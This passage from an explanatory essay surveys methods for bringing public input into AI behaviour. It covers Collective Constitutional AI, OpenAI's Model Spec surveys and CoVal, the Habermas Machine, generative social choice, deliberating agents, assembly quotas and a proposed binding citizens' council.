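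The constitution did change the model, since nothing else differed, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model obeyed it. Anthropic was also not obliged to use the result. According to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### OpenAI's surveys about its Model Spec

Anthropic's participants started with almost no existing text, whereas OpenAI checked whether the public agreed with a document it had already written. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some earlier changes to that document.

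For the larger project, published in August 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI chose prompts for which the best answer is debatable and had models write four answers to each. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, ranked the answers, explained their rankings and rated criteria for a good answer.

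A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI warns that this model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected its reading.

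Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted, deferred or rejected them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted changes on political content for a broad audience but declined or deferred changes on erotica and on political content tailored to particular audiences.

OpenAI had a good reason to be careful about tailored political content. Participants judged one answer at a time, and someone reading a single persuasive message can't see the effect of a campaign that sends millions of them. But the company made that judgment alone. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the document's highest-ranking rules, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

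The project concentrated on preferences that most participants shared. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later published about 15,000 of the criteria that participants had rated or written, covering 986 prompts. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. When an answer is scored, each criterion's weight is its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. One person's rating of 10 therefore counts as much as an average rating of 5 from sixteen people, which gives individuals with strong views a good deal of influence.

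A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version had one criterion to include Islamic context and another to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter version omits both. Hitzig and colleagues say the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

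They tested the scores on 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, who ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. OpenAI offers the data as a tool for measuring how models differ from what people want, and says the criteria represent the participants, not the company. OpenAI again invited comments when it reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026, but still wrote the document itself, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

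### An AI mediator

Neither company had its participants argue with one another. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in the journal *Science* in 2024, lets people respond to each other through an AI mediator. Its namesake is Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that the better argument should prevail over bargaining power. It works as follows:

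1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner.
4. The members read the winning statement and write criticisms, and the system uses these to produce a revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members often moved towards a shared view. The findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly demographically representative of Britain.

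The Habermas Machine does better than a survey on the reasons test, though members hear each other only through the mediator's wording. That wording matters because *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written summaries under-represent minority views and vary with the order in which the model receives people's contributions. Tessler and colleagues found that successful group statements did include dissenting views. The two findings are compatible because the Habermas Machine checks its drafts against predicted votes and then asks for criticism, while plain summarisation does neither. The researchers chose the questions, which were about British politics, so the experiments did not change any AI system's behaviour.

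### A slate that represents everyone

Generative social choice, a method from Sara Fish and colleagues (2024), accepts that a group may not agree on one statement. It produces a short list, or slate, and guarantees that large groups get a fair share of it. Suppose there are n people and room for k statements, and each person would give any statement a rating. A share of the slate belongs to every n/k people. The procedure is:

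1. Find the statement that n/k of the remaining people would all rate as highly as possible. In other words, maximize its (n/k)th-highest rating.
2. Assign it to the n/k people who rate it highest, and take them off the list.
3. Repeat until the slate is full.

If at least n/k people would all rate the same statement at or above a certain level, the guarantee requires that at least one of them get a statement he or she rates at or above that level.

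**Proof.** Take the first round in which the procedure assigns a statement to anyone in the group. Until then, every member was still on the list, so at least n/k of the people remaining would have rated the group's statement at the given level or above. The procedure chose the statement with the highest (n/k)th-highest rating, so everyone who received it, including the group's member, rates it at least that highly. ∎

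In the pet example, the first of the two utility tables can serve as ratings. For 100 people and a slate of two answers, each answer represents 50 people. The procedure picks A first, because 55 people rate it at 1, and removes 50 of them from the list. It then picks B for the remaining 50 people, 45 who prefer B and five who prefer A, all of whom rate B at 0.6 or more.

When the procedure can choose only one statement, the share is the whole population, so it picks the statement whose lowest rating is highest. This is the max-min rule, which is sensitive to extreme views. The ratings must also be comparable across people. The guarantee is modest, because a group has no complaint as long as one of its members is satisfied.

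In practice, a language model writes the statements and predicts people's ratings from what they have written, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those predictions are. Fish and colleagues tried the method on a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Of 100 participants, 93 felt that the slate of five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". A slate describes a disagreement but doesn't settle how one model should behave, unless the developer gives each view a share of the model's answers, as the proportional reward methods do.

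### Sending an agent instead

All these procedures require people to find time to take part. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (November 2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested AI agents that interview people and then deliberate for them. Each of the 746 American participants went through three processes in random order. Each process divided a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. For privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.

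| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
| Agent | Gave an interview to an agent, which then joined the discussion | 6.9 |
| Single model | Gave an interview to one model, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the effect on a questionnaire that people answered after each process. By the same calculation, the agents closed about 58% of the gap on the side-by-side comparison in the table and 40% on ratings during the process.

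Calling a conversation with four chatbots "direct" is also an overstatement, because nobody in the study heard another real person's reasons. Participants split evenly on how an agent would compare with a discussion among humans. However, Anthis and colleagues point out that agents could discuss private corporate information or technical topics that most people couldn't, though this study did not test that.

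An agent's influence depended on its instructions. In 5,947 discussions among agents for simulated people, the final budget came closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote at greater length, cooperated less or stated its preferences as numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them plainly. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did those running on Claude, while those running on Mistral's model had less. A person who knew this could gain influence by writing a better prompt, but if everyone did so, the agents would all be long-winded and uncooperative. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants about such manipulation, 80% were moderately or extremely worried.

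The agents agreed too easily when the task was open-ended. In 1,000 earlier discussions, they had to write a policy statement in ordinary language, and they agreed in the earliest possible round every time. The researchers switched to budgets because money for one priority has to come from another. The same caution applies to constitutions, because people may agree on "be respectful" and "be honest" but disagree about which should give way when the two conflict.

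### Choosing the members

People who volunteer for new forms of consultation differ from those who don't. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked survey respondents whether they would join a panel that mixed humans and AI. Those who said yes viewed AI more favourably, leaned further to the right and were more often men.

Organizers of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss an issue and recommend a policy, usually correct for such differences with quotas for traits such as age, gender and region. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, September 2026) shows what quotas can miss by simulating panels of 40 drawn from 1,151 British survey respondents and checking whether each panel matched the whole group's level of concern about climate change.

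| Quotas | Seats out of 40 in the wrong category of climate concern |
|---|---|
| None (random draw) | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic traits | 3.8 |
| The same, plus party | 3.6 |
| The same, plus climate concern | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did no better than chance, and adding party barely helped, even though party and climate concern are related. Kalayci and colleagues also showed people pairs of invented assembly members and asked which would represent them better. Shared politics mattered more than any demographic trait, as did shared concern about the climate when the assembly was about climate change. The samples were British and the members were hypothetical, so the exact effect sizes may not apply to AI.

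A representative sample should probably match the public's attitudes to AI as well as its demographics. Collective Constitutional AI matched its participants on age, gender, income and region, which doesn't guarantee the right mix of people who fear AI and people who like it. A quota for attitudes to AI would fix that, but organizers would have to rely on survey answers, which can be unreliable, and people who wanted a seat could give whichever answer was in short supply. Whoever chose the quotas would also gain some control over the result.

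### Making the result bind

No developer had to act on the result of any of these procedures. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a way to change that without a legal mandate. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years and choose three constitutions, and a company would have to train a model on one of them to sell it to the federal government. AI companies, research organizations, and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could propose constitutions. Council members would first spend three months learning about AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would assess the candidates and could ask the council to reconsider if AI capabilities changed.

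The proposal does well on participation, and its petition route gives outsiders some influence over the agenda. Its power over companies depends on how much they want federal contracts. They could refuse, or sell different models to other customers, though Frazier expects few companies to give up federal business and many private customers to want the same standard. A company could also submit the constitution it already uses. If the council chose it, the company would gain public approval without changing anything, which would be acceptable if the council had seriously considered the alternatives.

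If the council voted by simple majority, 51 members could choose all three constitutions. A proportional rule like that of generative social choice would give any 34 members a claim to one of them. But each company would then pick its favourite of the three, and all of them might pick the one that only a third of the council wanted. Very small minorities might have no voice at all, since a group that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of having no members on a random panel of 100. Protection for such groups has to come from outside the vote, for example from rights that no constitution may override.

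About one person in 25 lives in the United States, but people everywhere use American models, so a national sample leaves out many of the people affected. OpenAI's sample covered 19 countries but excluded anyone who couldn't read English. Giving each country its own constitution would work for matters such as tone or domestic politics, but much less well for dangerous capabilities, because a model that helps people in one country can harm people in another. A binding decision by the wrong group may be worse than a consultation that a company is free to ignore, so a process with more power needs broader participation.

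**Expertise.** Most people know little about how AI systems work or fail. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) proposes that the public set values and priorities and that experts put them into practice. This is a reasonable start, but some decisions involve both. Whether to allow tailored political content, for example, is a question of values that also depends on expert judgement about the risk of mass persuasion. The council's three months of briefing are meant to narrow the gap in knowledge between its members and experts. However, experts from government and industry would compile the briefing material, so critics of industry would need to contribute too.

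**Consultation without power.** People may lose patience with procedures that ask for their views and change little. Rose argues that public input builds trust, citing Taiwan, where trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as it adopted new digital forms of consultation. But Taiwan also changed its government in 2016 and handled the first year of the pandemic unusually well, so consultation can't explain the whole rise. A company that won't bind itself to the public's decision could still promise, before consulting the public, to publish each proposal that wins broad support and explain why it rejects any of them. OpenAI did part of this by releasing its data and explaining some of its rejections, but it chose the prompts and judged the proposals itself.
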